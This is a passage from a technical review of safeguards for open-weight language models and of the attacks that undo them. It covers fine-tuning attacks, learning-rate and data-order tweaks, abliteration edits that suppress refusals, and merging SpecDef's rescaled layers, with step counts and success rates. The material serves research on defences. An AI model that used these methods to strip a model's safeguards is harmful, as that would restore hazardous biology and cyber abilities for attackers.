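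In the 2024 tests, a model with RepNoise scored only 0.08 to 0.13 for harmfulness after the fine-tuning attacks described above. Qi and colleagues soon found that RepNoise performed much worse when they made small changes to the tests.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, started from a weakness of refusal training. Attackers keep finding new prompts that get past refusals, but the model still has to form some internal representation of the harmful answer. Circuit breaking tries to disrupt that representation, so that the answer breaks down whichever prompt led to it. Its main form minimises

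L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h(harmful text), h₀(harmful text))) + c₂ · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖

The cosine is 1 when the new representation points in the same direction as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. The max(0, …) stops training from pushing them past a right angle. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the harmful-text term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. The harmful examples are mostly answers without the requests, because the requests would trigger the model's existing refusals.

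Circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten tests, nine of them attacks, from 38% to 4% on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with almost no loss of general ability. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the numbers that the model receives in place of words, which only someone running the model can change directly.

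Representations that are orthogonal to the originals may still contain all the original information. Suppose two harmful passages have the representations (3, 4) and (1, 2). Rotating both clockwise by 90 degrees gives (4, −3) and (2, −1). Each is orthogonal to its original, so the penalty on harmful text is zero. But the passages are as easy to tell apart as before, and rotating them back restores the originals exactly. The penalty formula permits this outcome, although training a real network may not produce such a simple rotation.

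### The reversibility argument

Many researchers expect all safeguards of this sort to fail against someone who holds the weights. Their reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The blocked capability is still encoded in the weights.
2. The safeguard is a small change to the weights, which the developer found by optimization, meaning by following gradients.
3. The attacker can compute the same gradients.
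4. Recovering an ability takes less data than learning it the first time.

The conclusion is that a holder can reverse every such safeguard, at far less than the cost of building the ability from nothing.

### Whether the capability is still there

Refusal training leaves the hazardous capability in the model by design. Unlearning is meant to remove it, so whether any of it remains has to be tested. If the model answers more of the hazardous questions after retraining, that doesn't prove the capability survived unlearning, because the model may have learned the answers from the attacker's data.

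Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested whether retraining recovers knowledge still in the weights or teaches it again. They divided the hazardous material into two parts with as little overlap as possible and made an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model unlearn both. Then they retrained it on the larger part and tested it only on the smaller. The unlearning method RMU had cut the biology score from 64% to 27%, and retraining raised it to 50%. The cybersecurity score fell from 58% to 29% and returned to 55%, recovering about nine-tenths of the loss. The retraining data contained little about the tested facts, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning. A linear probe's failure to find knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

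In the same experiments, however, Xiao and colleagues' own method, added to two earlier techniques, held the biology score to 26% after the same attack, practically the level of guessing. General knowledge stayed within a point of the original. The attack consisted only of further training on related material, and failing to recover knowledge doesn't prove that it is absent. Still, the first premise holds only as a general pattern, with at least one apparent exception.

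### Small changes and shared gradients

All the methods above use gradient descent to find their changes, which makes that half of the second premise true. The changes vary in size. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only three neighbouring layers, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes RMU's efficiency to this narrow focus. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers as a low-rank add-on, which can alter the weights in only a few independent directions. RepNoise is the clearest exception, because it makes changes throughout the network.

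Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why such changes are easy to reverse. Representations vary a lot along a few directions, which they call dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor components. Unlearning mostly moves the dominant ones. For each direction, the share of the change that an attacker undoes in T training steps is approximately

1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

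where σ² is the variance of the representations along that direction and k is a positive constant. If k·σ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction, ten steps undo more than 99% of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of that variance, ten steps undo about 5%. Their method works by moving the unlearning into the minor directions.

This theorem applies to a simplified model in which the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights. Real networks don't respond linearly, but the measurements showed the same pattern, with attacks often undoing over 90% of the change along dominant directions. The theorem explains why ordinary unlearning fails quickly, but it also predicts that a safeguard found by the same kind of optimization can last much longer.

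An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients using their own examples of the behaviour they want, without the developer's data or the original model. But having gradients doesn't guarantee rapid progress, because the steps they allow may be too small to help or large enough to wreck the model.

A change that is easy to make may also be hard to reverse. Cryptographers use functions that are quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. The second and third premises don't rule out a safeguard with that property. Nobody has shown that refusal training, RMU, RepNoise or circuit breaking has it, and the experiments indicate that they don't.

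### How quickly abilities return

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, but suppressed knowledge has been recovered with far less data. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then tried to reverse them with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. They recovered more than 30 percentage points on WMDP-Bio for every method that had left the model working well. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

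A model can score high for harmfulness after fine-tuning without having recovered an earlier ability. In the 2024 RepNoise experiments, a network with random weights scored 0.82 to 0.86 for harmfulness after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful answers, which was higher than the retrained Llama model. The random network had no earlier ability to recover and had only learned to imitate the text. Scores on unseen factual questions are harder to raise by imitation.

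*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) has the fairest comparison so far of how quickly attacks succeed. The team downloaded protected versions of 8-billion-weight Llama models that other researchers had already made public, so that their own implementation mistakes wouldn't count against a method. They fine-tuned each model on WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. An attack succeeded if the score passed 60% within 510 steps. They ran the attack three times at each of five step sizes.

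Besides RMU, RepNoise and circuit breaking, the table covers five unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the model's error on hazardous text while keeping it low elsewhere. NPO treats hazardous text as a reply that people disliked, SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and NPO-SAM adds training meant to make the result more stable. ELM aims to erase a whole concept. The last two columns give the average number of steps the attack took to pass 60%, or its final score if it used up its steps first.

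| Safeguard | Score before attack | Smallest step size | Largest step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 120 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 26% | failed (56%) | 23 steps |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 steps; not every run succeeded | 23 steps |
| SimNPO | 34% | failed (50%) | 30 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | failed (47%) | 33 steps |
| NPO | 28% | failed (51%) | 46 steps |
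| GradDiff | 23% | failed (44%) | 50 steps |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | failed (46%) | 63 steps |

An evaluator who tried only the smallest step size would have reported that six of the eight safeguards held. With the largest, all of them failed within 63 steps, less than half of one pass through the training questions. RepNoise, which the comparison's first author invented, did no better than the rest.

An attacker would pick whichever step size works best on each model. For NPO-SAM, a slightly smaller step size worked best and needed only 43 steps. At the best tested setting for each model, the protected models needed 20 to 50 steps, compared with 10 for the unprotected model. The unprotected model started below 60% and needed training too, so a locking factor makes sense here, unlike in most tests of unlearning. The models are about the same size, so a step takes roughly the same compute on each.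 The factor κ is therefore between 2 and 5, or one to a little over two bits of security.

These figures are rough. The step counts of single runs are multiples of 10, so 10 may be only the first point at which anyone checked, and the true factor could be somewhat higher. With 255 test questions, a score near 60% also has a standard error of about three points. Even allowing for both problems, a factor of 5 would not deter an attacker, because 63 steps on a model this size is a trivial amount of computing.

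### Tampering as a way of testing

Prompts alone would have given a very different picture of these safeguards. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models, most of them saved at different stages of training. Five attacks worked through prompts, and six tampered with the weights or the internal activity. Here are the WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from each of three methods, where the original model scored 70%:

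| Safeguard | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |

Of the eight methods, circuit breaking best balanced forgetting biology with keeping other abilities. Prompt attacks had little effect on it, but tampering restored nearly all of the forgotten biology. A developer who tests a model only with prompts before releasing the weights can therefore badly misjudge the risk. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering.

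They also recommend tampering as a test for models that will stay hosted. Evaluators can never try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on the worst that exists. Engineers handle similar uncertainty by testing structures under heavier loads than they expect in use, and fine-tuning can serve as the heavier load. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat private attacks from AISI on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. All the evidence on unlearning comes from versions of a single 8-billion-weight model.

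### Whether "every" is justified

Casper and colleagues state the general conclusion that, with enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards. If "enough" has no limit, this is true but uninformative, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can train a new model. Nobody has proved the claim that matters to a developer, which is that undoing the safeguards will always take little data and compute. Of the argument's four premises, only the one about gradients is certain. The other three describe how the published methods have behaved so far, mostly on models of around 8 billion weights, and Xiao and colleagues' result is an apparent exception.

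The record is still consistent enough that developers who fine-tune a safeguard into a model and publish the weights should assume someone can remove it for a few dollars, unless there is a specific reason to think one of the premises is false.

### Three ways out

An attacker will recover a capability if it is present in the weights, the route back to it is short, and the attacker has everything needed to follow that route. A lasting safeguard has to make at least one of these conditions false.

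If a model never saw the hazardous material in training, an attacker has no capability to recover and has to teach the model the subject. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole fields of science out of the training data seems to produce more durable safeguards than filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues have proved that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

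A safeguard can make a capability hard to recover even though the model still has it. This requires breaking the second or fourth premise, either by training the model in advance against simulated attacks or by arranging the weights so that further training is slow or fails. In the February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues arrange the weights this way with a method called SpecDef, but they also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by enlarging the model.

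Another defence is to withhold part of what an attacker needs to run the model, using keys, scrambled programs or special chips. Without a complete working model, the attacker can't compute useful gradients. Rosati and colleagues see no way to get real security guarantees by slowing down training, so they suggest hardware checks and forms of encryption as possible routes.

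## Training a model against simulated tampering

Developers usually judge refusal training or unlearning by how safe the model is when training ends, but a model with released weights should be judged by how safe it is after someone has attacked it. Developers can aim for this directly by attacking copies of the model during training and adjusting the original until the attacked copies stay safe.

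In the toy model, an attacker needed five updates to bring the weight *w* from 3 to below 1, where the refusals stopped. Suppose the developer simulates that attack on a copy, and the copy complies. Raising the original *w* to 3.1 prevents this, because five updates then bring it down only to 1.02. For the refusals to survive ten updates, *w* has to start above 9.3. The bread recipe's score doesn't depend on *w*, so the model still answers that request. But the training doesn't stop an attack the developer never simulated, in which steps five times as large bring *w* to 0 in a single update from any starting value.

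### How TAR works

The best-known method of this kind is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed mainly to keep models from regaining hazardous knowledge. It looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR measures how unsafe the attacked model is. L_retain measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities before any attack. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two losses and were 4 and 1 in the biology version.

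Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, a method related to RMU. It assigns each token (a word or part of a word) its own random direction and pushes the token's representation toward that direction whenever the token occurs in hazardous text.

An inner loop then simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. Stopping at any earlier step gives a shorter attack, so a single run provides attacks of many lengths.

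In the outer loop, the defender measures L_TR at the attacked weights, computes which change would make the attacked copy safer, and applies that change to the original weights. The biology version used 750 of these outer updates. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every original weight through all the attacker's steps, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR instead assumes that any change to the original weights carries over in full to the attacked ones. In the toy model, raising *w* by 1 raises the attacked *w* by only 0.33 after five updates, so the approximation gets the direction right but overstates the effect about threefold.

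For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising the attacked model's entropy than by maximising the attacker's error. When they maximised the error, the model learned to make it rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker then quickly recovered. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With four options, it is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. High entropy after an attack means that the model is still close to guessing. In one test the attacker's error stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than one in a thousand. For refusals, L_TR instead rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

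L_retain is the sum of the model's error on harmless text and the distance its representations of that text have moved since the initial safeguard was applied. Without a term like this, the easiest way to resist tampering would be to fill the weights with noise.

### The original results

According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after tests with 28 attacks. The revised paper reports 26 attacks on the biology version and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity versions, most of them 500 steps long. The first three columns of results below give scores on the hazardous-knowledge test, and the attacked scores are averages over all the attacks. The last column gives general-knowledge scores before and after TAR, with no attack.

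| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, attacked | TAR, attacked | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 71% | 65% | 35% | 67% → 55% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 46% | 27% | 68% → 57% |
| Cybersecurity | 46% | 42% | 29% | 68% → 61% |

On average, attacks undid RMU almost completely but left the TAR models' scores fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. TAR lowered the models' general-knowledge scores by about 11 points. With λ₁ set to 1, the biology version scored 63% on general knowledge, but its average biology score after attacks rose to 40%.

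The version for refusals was much weaker. After attacks, the model complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation rating fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Nearly all of TAR's resistance came from training against simulated attacks. With the initial safeguard alone, the average biology score after attacks was 62%. Simulating longer attacks made the protection last longer, and training on 64-step attacks helped against attacks several times that length.

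The choice of simulated attacks also mattered. Earlier versions of TAR had failed against a two-stage fine-tuning attack. This type of attack restored the biology score to 59% when the team left it out of the simulations, but only to 30% when they included it. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. The results also show that TAR gave little protection against this attack until developers knew to simulate it.

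### Models that break when someone misuses them

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) takes a different approach with a method called SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model rather than fail, so that the attacker ends up with something useless. The paper adapts the idea of self-destructing models, which Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2023, to large language models.

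SEAM works with two gradients. One, g_harm, belongs to the model's error on harmful answers, and the other, g_good, to its error on harmless ones. Training minimises

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_harm, g_good)

Minimising the cosine pushes the gradients toward opposite directions, where the cosine is −1. L_unlearn makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, which forces an attacker to take more steps and do more damage. L_refuse keeps the model good at refusing, and also turned out to keep its other abilities stable.

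Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of its error on harmless and harmful answers are g_good = (1, 0) and g_harm = (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between them is −0.8. An attacker takes a step of 0.1 against g_harm, which moves the weights by (0.08, −0.06). This lowers the error on harmful answers by 0.1, as the attacker wanted, but raises the error on harmless ones by 0.08, and after many such steps the model can't write a coherent sentence.

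Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using 1,000 harmful examples and five attack strengths. Without SEAM, harmfulness rose to between 47% and 80%, and the average score on four general tests stayed near 50%. SEAM kept harmfulness at or below 6%, and the general score fell to 48% under the weakest attack and about 26% under the two strongest, which is close to random guessing on some of the tests. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the general score by less than one point, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original.

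In theory, an attacker could avoid the trap. In the example with two weights, changing only the second weight would reduce the harmful error and leave the harmless error unchanged. Wang and colleagues tried attacks that mix in harmless data to protect the model's abilities, and harmfulness stayed below 10%. They count a model as compromised if harmfulness is above 10% and the general score is above 30%. One of the five attacks met that standard on each of two other models, both Llama 3, although harmfulness reached only 13% and 18%, compared with nearly 80% without SEAM.

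They also tried to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 new examples, but its general score barely changed. They conclude that recovery might take as many resources as training from scratch. However, an attacker who downloaded the model doesn't need to repair it, because they still have the original file. A collapse wastes one run, and they can start again with a different attack.

### Running the same attacks again

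Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise, the method that scrambles representations of harmful text. They used the inventors' published models and mostly kept to fine-tuning attacks that the inventors claimed these models could withstand. Small changes to the tests reversed the results.

Chance alone made a large difference to how well attacks worked. The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also ran three of the attacks on TAR five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the third reached a biology score of about 45%, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%.

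The published figures were within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine results that happened to favour the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues later traced TAR's favourable results to a software library that had ignored their random seeds, so their tests used only data orderings that had already appeared in the model's training. After correcting the fault, they found that TAR held up consistently for 500 steps, but that its performance varied between runs by 1,000 steps.

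An unreliable attack still takes little compute. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, so recovery takes five times the compute of a single run.

The same attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program instead of RepNoise's original code. RepNoise then did no better than no defence.

Changing only the learning-rate schedule made an attack on TAR succeed every time. Qi and colleagues chose this change after finding that some attacks failed because their first few updates produced enormous gradients, which wrecked the model before it could learn anything. TAR offered little resistance to an attack designed to avoid this instability.

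The original TAR paper had already reported another weakness: the safeguard largely broke under fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. But only two of the 28 attacks used this method, and the headline result was an average. Twenty of the 28 used the same method and data with different settings. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 65%, the average is 28%, which looks like a success even though an attacker would use one of the two.

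The format of the questions also affected the results. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's chat format and had people or another model grade its full answers, it scored above 45% without any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous biology in supposedly harmless data, and their corrected model no longer had the problem.

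Neither RepNoise nor TAR removed what it was meant to remove. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the text used to preserve its other abilities during training restored most of its biology score.

### Damage to ordinary abilities

TAR also did more harm to the model than the original tests had shown. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues added tests in which the model has to write out an answer:

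| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66% | 56% | 55% |
| School mathematics | 74% | 2% | 5% |
| Programming | 55% | 4% | 21% |
| Mixed reasoning | 56% | 3% | 25% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4% | 30% | 19% |

The model often wrote nonsense and had lost nearly all its ability to do school mathematics, although the first row alone shows only a moderate decline. It also answered other kinds of harmful requests more often, possibly because the new training had weakened its earlier refusals.

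Biology knowledge was better hidden in the corrected model than in the first, but the corrected model was more likely to produce garbled text when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Because a badly damaged model is also hard to retrain, a high score for tamper resistance has to come with a broad test of what the model can still do.

### What the defences still achieve

Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may require more effort from attackers in some cases and that later versions may do better. Some attacks on TAR remained unreliable. Qi and colleagues also credit both teams with clearly defining what they were defending against, which made it possible to check the teams' claims. RepNoise's inventors had themselves reported that large step sizes break the method.

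The February 2026 comparison by Rosati and colleagues shows roughly how much more training an attacker needs against TAR. The protected model started with a biology score of 29%. At the smallest step size, it had reached 31% after 510 steps. At the two largest, it passed 60% after about 66 steps, compared with 10 steps for the unprotected model at its fastest. The locking factor is therefore between 6 and 7, or a little under three bits of security. This is the highest factor among the nine safeguards in the comparison that developers trained into a finished model. The other eight had factors between 2 and 5, but even 66 steps is too few to deter an attacker.

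These attackers trained on test questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues had mostly used biology texts. That difference may explain part of the gap between 66 steps and the 500 that TAR had seemed to withstand, though an attacker can use either kind of data.

### Bypassing the safeguard without training

TAR and SEAM assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. But a model that has only learned to refuse can already do most of what the attacker wants. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could get harmful answers from protected models without training them. Their more effective attack edits the weights to suppress the internal signal behind refusals. People already use this kind of edit to make many of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

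The table shows the share of harmful requests that 8-billion-weight Llama models answered, before and after the edit, on three standard sets of requests.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM barely helped against the edit, because its trap depends on the attacker following the gradient of the harmful error, and the edit doesn't follow any gradient. The model didn't self-destruct either, since its general knowledge score only fell from 63% to 62% after the edit.

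TAR held up better, but the paper is inconsistent about how much better. Another table gives TAR 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both safeguards, and their TAR simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, so the published version might have done better. Their TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 68% to 47%.

These figures somewhat overstate what a single edited model would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. Ten well-chosen variants still achieved 85% of the full result on average. Their other attack, which manipulated the beginning of the model's reply, had little effect on the larger models but raised the share of answered requests from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model with SEAM.

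Wang and colleagues had already found the same weakness. In an appendix, they report that a direct edit succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM, compared with 99% against the original model. Training the model on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also reports that manipulating either the prompts or the internal representations of three models substantially increased harmful answers. One of these models had a self-destructive safeguard, and another had been pretrained with safety in mind. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights separately before releasing a model.

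As a partial remedy, Kuo and colleagues added the edit to the simulated attacks. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), edits a copy of the model during training and then makes the edited copy worse at producing harmful text. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, ART cut the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. TAR and ART together cut the success rate to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. On a much smaller model, ART alone cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

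### Testing against the attacks one has thought of

A cipher designer can make a similar mistake. Codebreakers solve simple substitution ciphers by counting letters, so the designer might give common letters several symbols each, until every symbol appears equally often. The cipher now passes any test based on counting single symbols, but it still has the patterns the designer didn't measure. A codebreaker who counts pairs can still break it, because Q is still nearly always followed by U.

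TAR's objective has the same weakness. Its first term averages over the attacks the developer chose to simulate, while the security standard for released weights depends on the attack in the family that needs the fewest resources. Lowering the average doesn't guarantee that this attack becomes any harder, even if it differs from a simulated one only in the order of its data.

Adding each newly discovered attack to the simulations helps, as TAR's two-stage attack and ART both show. But a developer can't retrain copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The attacker chooses a method after release, with the finished weights and often the training code to study.

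The tests so far have been narrow, and outsiders have usually needed only modest changes to find an attack that works. Training against a very broad range of simulated attacks might still generalise well enough. Antivirus companies and aircraft designers also rely on testing against threats they can imagine.

### The case for making accidents harder

Training against simulated tampering makes more sense when the people fine-tuning the model aren't trying to defeat its safeguards. Rosati and colleagues call this the "safety regime", as opposed to the "security regime" of motivated attackers. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer messages won't try several random seeds or study the defence. Even a small increase in the effort needed to undo a safeguard could keep the company from accidentally weakening the model's refusals.

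SEAM has the best evidence for this use. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data mixed with some harmful examples, as might happen if a company failed to clean its data. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, harmfulness reached 77% without SEAM and 10% with it, and the SEAM model kept its general abilities. They also fine-tuned models on questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Afterwards, the SEAM model refused 98% of unsafe requests, compared with 90% for the original, and wrongly refused fewer safe ones.

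Some customisation of a TAR model is safe. Fine-tuning one on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and left its biology score at 30%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users have to keep hazardous biology out of their data, or the resulting model may perform poorly. This would be a serious restriction for a vaccine laboratory, whose ordinary documents the safeguard may treat as hazardous.

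Developers also have to test whether a safeguard protects against accidental removal. RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, and TAR failed after training on text it was supposed to preserve. Neither case required hazardous data, so an honest user could remove either safeguard by mistake. Developers who claim this protection should therefore fine-tune the safeguarded model on the kinds of data their customers have, then check both its hazardous and its useful abilities.

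## Making fine-tuning slow or expensive

TAR and SEAM both use training to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model. A developer could instead try to make fine-tuning on any data more expensive. The total cost is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the cost of each step. SpecDef (Rosati et al., February 2026) rewrites the weights so that training either takes far more steps or ruins the model. DLR-Lock (Sakamoto et al., Apple) changes the architecture so that each step costs more. Both methods also slow down harmless fine-tuning.

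### Why sharp curvature forces small steps

A gradient gives the slope of the error at the model's current weights, and it is a reliable guide only nearby. How quickly it becomes unreliable depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Suppose the error for a single weight *w* is ½L*w*², where L is the curvature. The gradient is L*w*, so an update with step size η turns *w* into

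(1 − ηL) · *w*

With a step size of η = 1/L, a single update brings the weight to the minimum at zero. If η is between 1/L and 2/L, the weight overshoots but still gets closer with each update. Above 2/L, it moves further away with each update, and training diverges. The attacker can therefore use any step size below 1 when L is 2, but must stay below 0.0001 when L is 20,000.

A real model has a different curvature in each direction, and plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of them. The steepest direction sets the limit, so progress along the flat directions is slow. For such a model, L is the smoothness constant, an upper limit on the curvature in any direction. Rosati and colleagues start from two standard results about the number of steps k. Ordinary gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is smaller than ε once

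k ≥ L²D² / ε²

Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to the updates, gets within ε of the lowest error on a bowl-shaped error surface once

k ≥ √(2LD² / ε) − 1

In both formulas, D is the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100 million in the first formula and by about 100 in the second.

Increasing D would also slow the attacker, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to move it further away have failed. A developer could also try to start the attacker at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error. However, local minima with a high error are rare and hard to find in large networks, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. The remaining option is to change L.

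Each formula gives a number of steps that is always enough but not always necessary. No method that uses only gradients can beat Nesterov's on the hardest problems with a given L, but a particular model may be much easier to train. A large L therefore removes the attacker's guarantee of fast training but doesn't ensure that training will be slow, which is what the developer needs.

### Different weights with the same outputs

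A network with one weight in each layer shows both effects. Its output is

y = *v* · max(0, *u* · x)

Suppose *u* and *v* are both 1, the input x is 1, and an attacker wants to raise the output from 1 to 2. With the squared error (y − 2)², the curvature is 2*v*² with respect to *u* and 2*u*² with respect to *v*, so both start at 2. With a step size of 0.1, the first three updates raise the output to 1.44, 1.78 and 1.94.

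Now the developer divides *u* by 10 and multiplies *v* by 10. The output stays the same for every input, but the curvature becomes 200 for *u* and 0.02 for *v*. If the attacker keeps the step size of 0.1, the first update raises the output from 1 to 21. The second makes *u* negative, after which the network's output and gradient are both zero.

The attacker can recover by using a step size of 0.005. A single update then raises *u* from 0.1 to 0.2, and the output reaches 2. So the steep curvature didn't protect this network from an attacker with the right step size. It would have slowed the attacker if the task had required changing *v*. At a step size of 0.005, each update moves *v* only 0.01% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes about 6,900 updates, compared with about three for the original weights at a step size of 0.1.

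The ratio between the two curvatures is now 10,000, the fourth power of the scaling factor. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the ratio grows at least this fast for pairs of matrices too. They then trained two 64-by-64 matrices after scaling them by a factor of 100. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three step sizes and got stuck at a high error at the third. Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, succeeded at all three, although more slowly than before. An attacker can also undo the scaling, since the imbalance between the layers is easy to see and evening it out takes almost no computation.

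### How SpecDef works

SpecDef applies the same idea to large models. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor α. After each of these matrices, it inserts a new layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

For example, a matrix that triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1. With α = 10,000, SpecDef would enlarge the first singular value to 30,000 and add a layer that divides the first number by 10,000, so the two layers together would still triple that number.

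Rosati and colleagues prove that the model's steepest curvature is at least the largest singular value of such a matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the rest of the network. These factors can be close to zero if neighbouring layers barely respond to the enlarged direction, so SpecDef enlarges several directions in several layers. In small test networks, increasing a matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the measured curvature from about 1.5 to 580.

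Many language models learn nothing at step sizes below about one millionth. If the curvature is high enough, any step size small enough to keep training stable is too small to have an effect. Developers would run SpecDef once, before release, and it takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b.

### Results when nobody tries to undo it

In the main test, the team applied SpecDef to five layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, an attacker needed 20 to 120 training steps to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio, depending on the step size. With α = 10,000, every run ruined the model within about ten steps at all five step sizes, and the score stayed at around 20%. A model counted as ruined if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Before any attack, SpecDef changed the model's scores on general tests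 by no more than about one point, even with α set to a billion.

The results were similar for images. After developers removed a Van Gogh style from the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning restored it within ten passes over the training data, despite two earlier defences. With SpecDef, the style hadn't returned after 50 passes.

Setting α too low can help the attacker. On gpt-oss-20b with α = 1,000, runs at the smallest step size reached the 60% target in an average of 16 steps, compared with 580 without SpecDef. At least one of those runs doubled the model's perplexity, however. Larger singular values produce larger gradients, which speed up training until the steps become too big for the curvature. With α = 10,000, every run ruined the model. But some runs that fine-tuned the Llama model on harmful answers still succeeded at α = 10,000, and it took α = 1 million to stop them all.

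Three training methods designed to cope with steep curvature also failed when α was high enough. Muon, the best of them, ruined the model in every run with α = 100,000.

All these attackers fine-tuned the model without modifying it first. SpecDef might therefore stop a company from accidentally training away a model's refusals, but only by stopping the company from fine-tuning the model at all.

### What it costs to undo

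Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure. An attacker who recognises an enlarged matrix and the layer that compensates for it can merge them back into the original matrix. A developer might find a way to disguise the pair, so the paper's two limit theorems cover a much broader class of methods.

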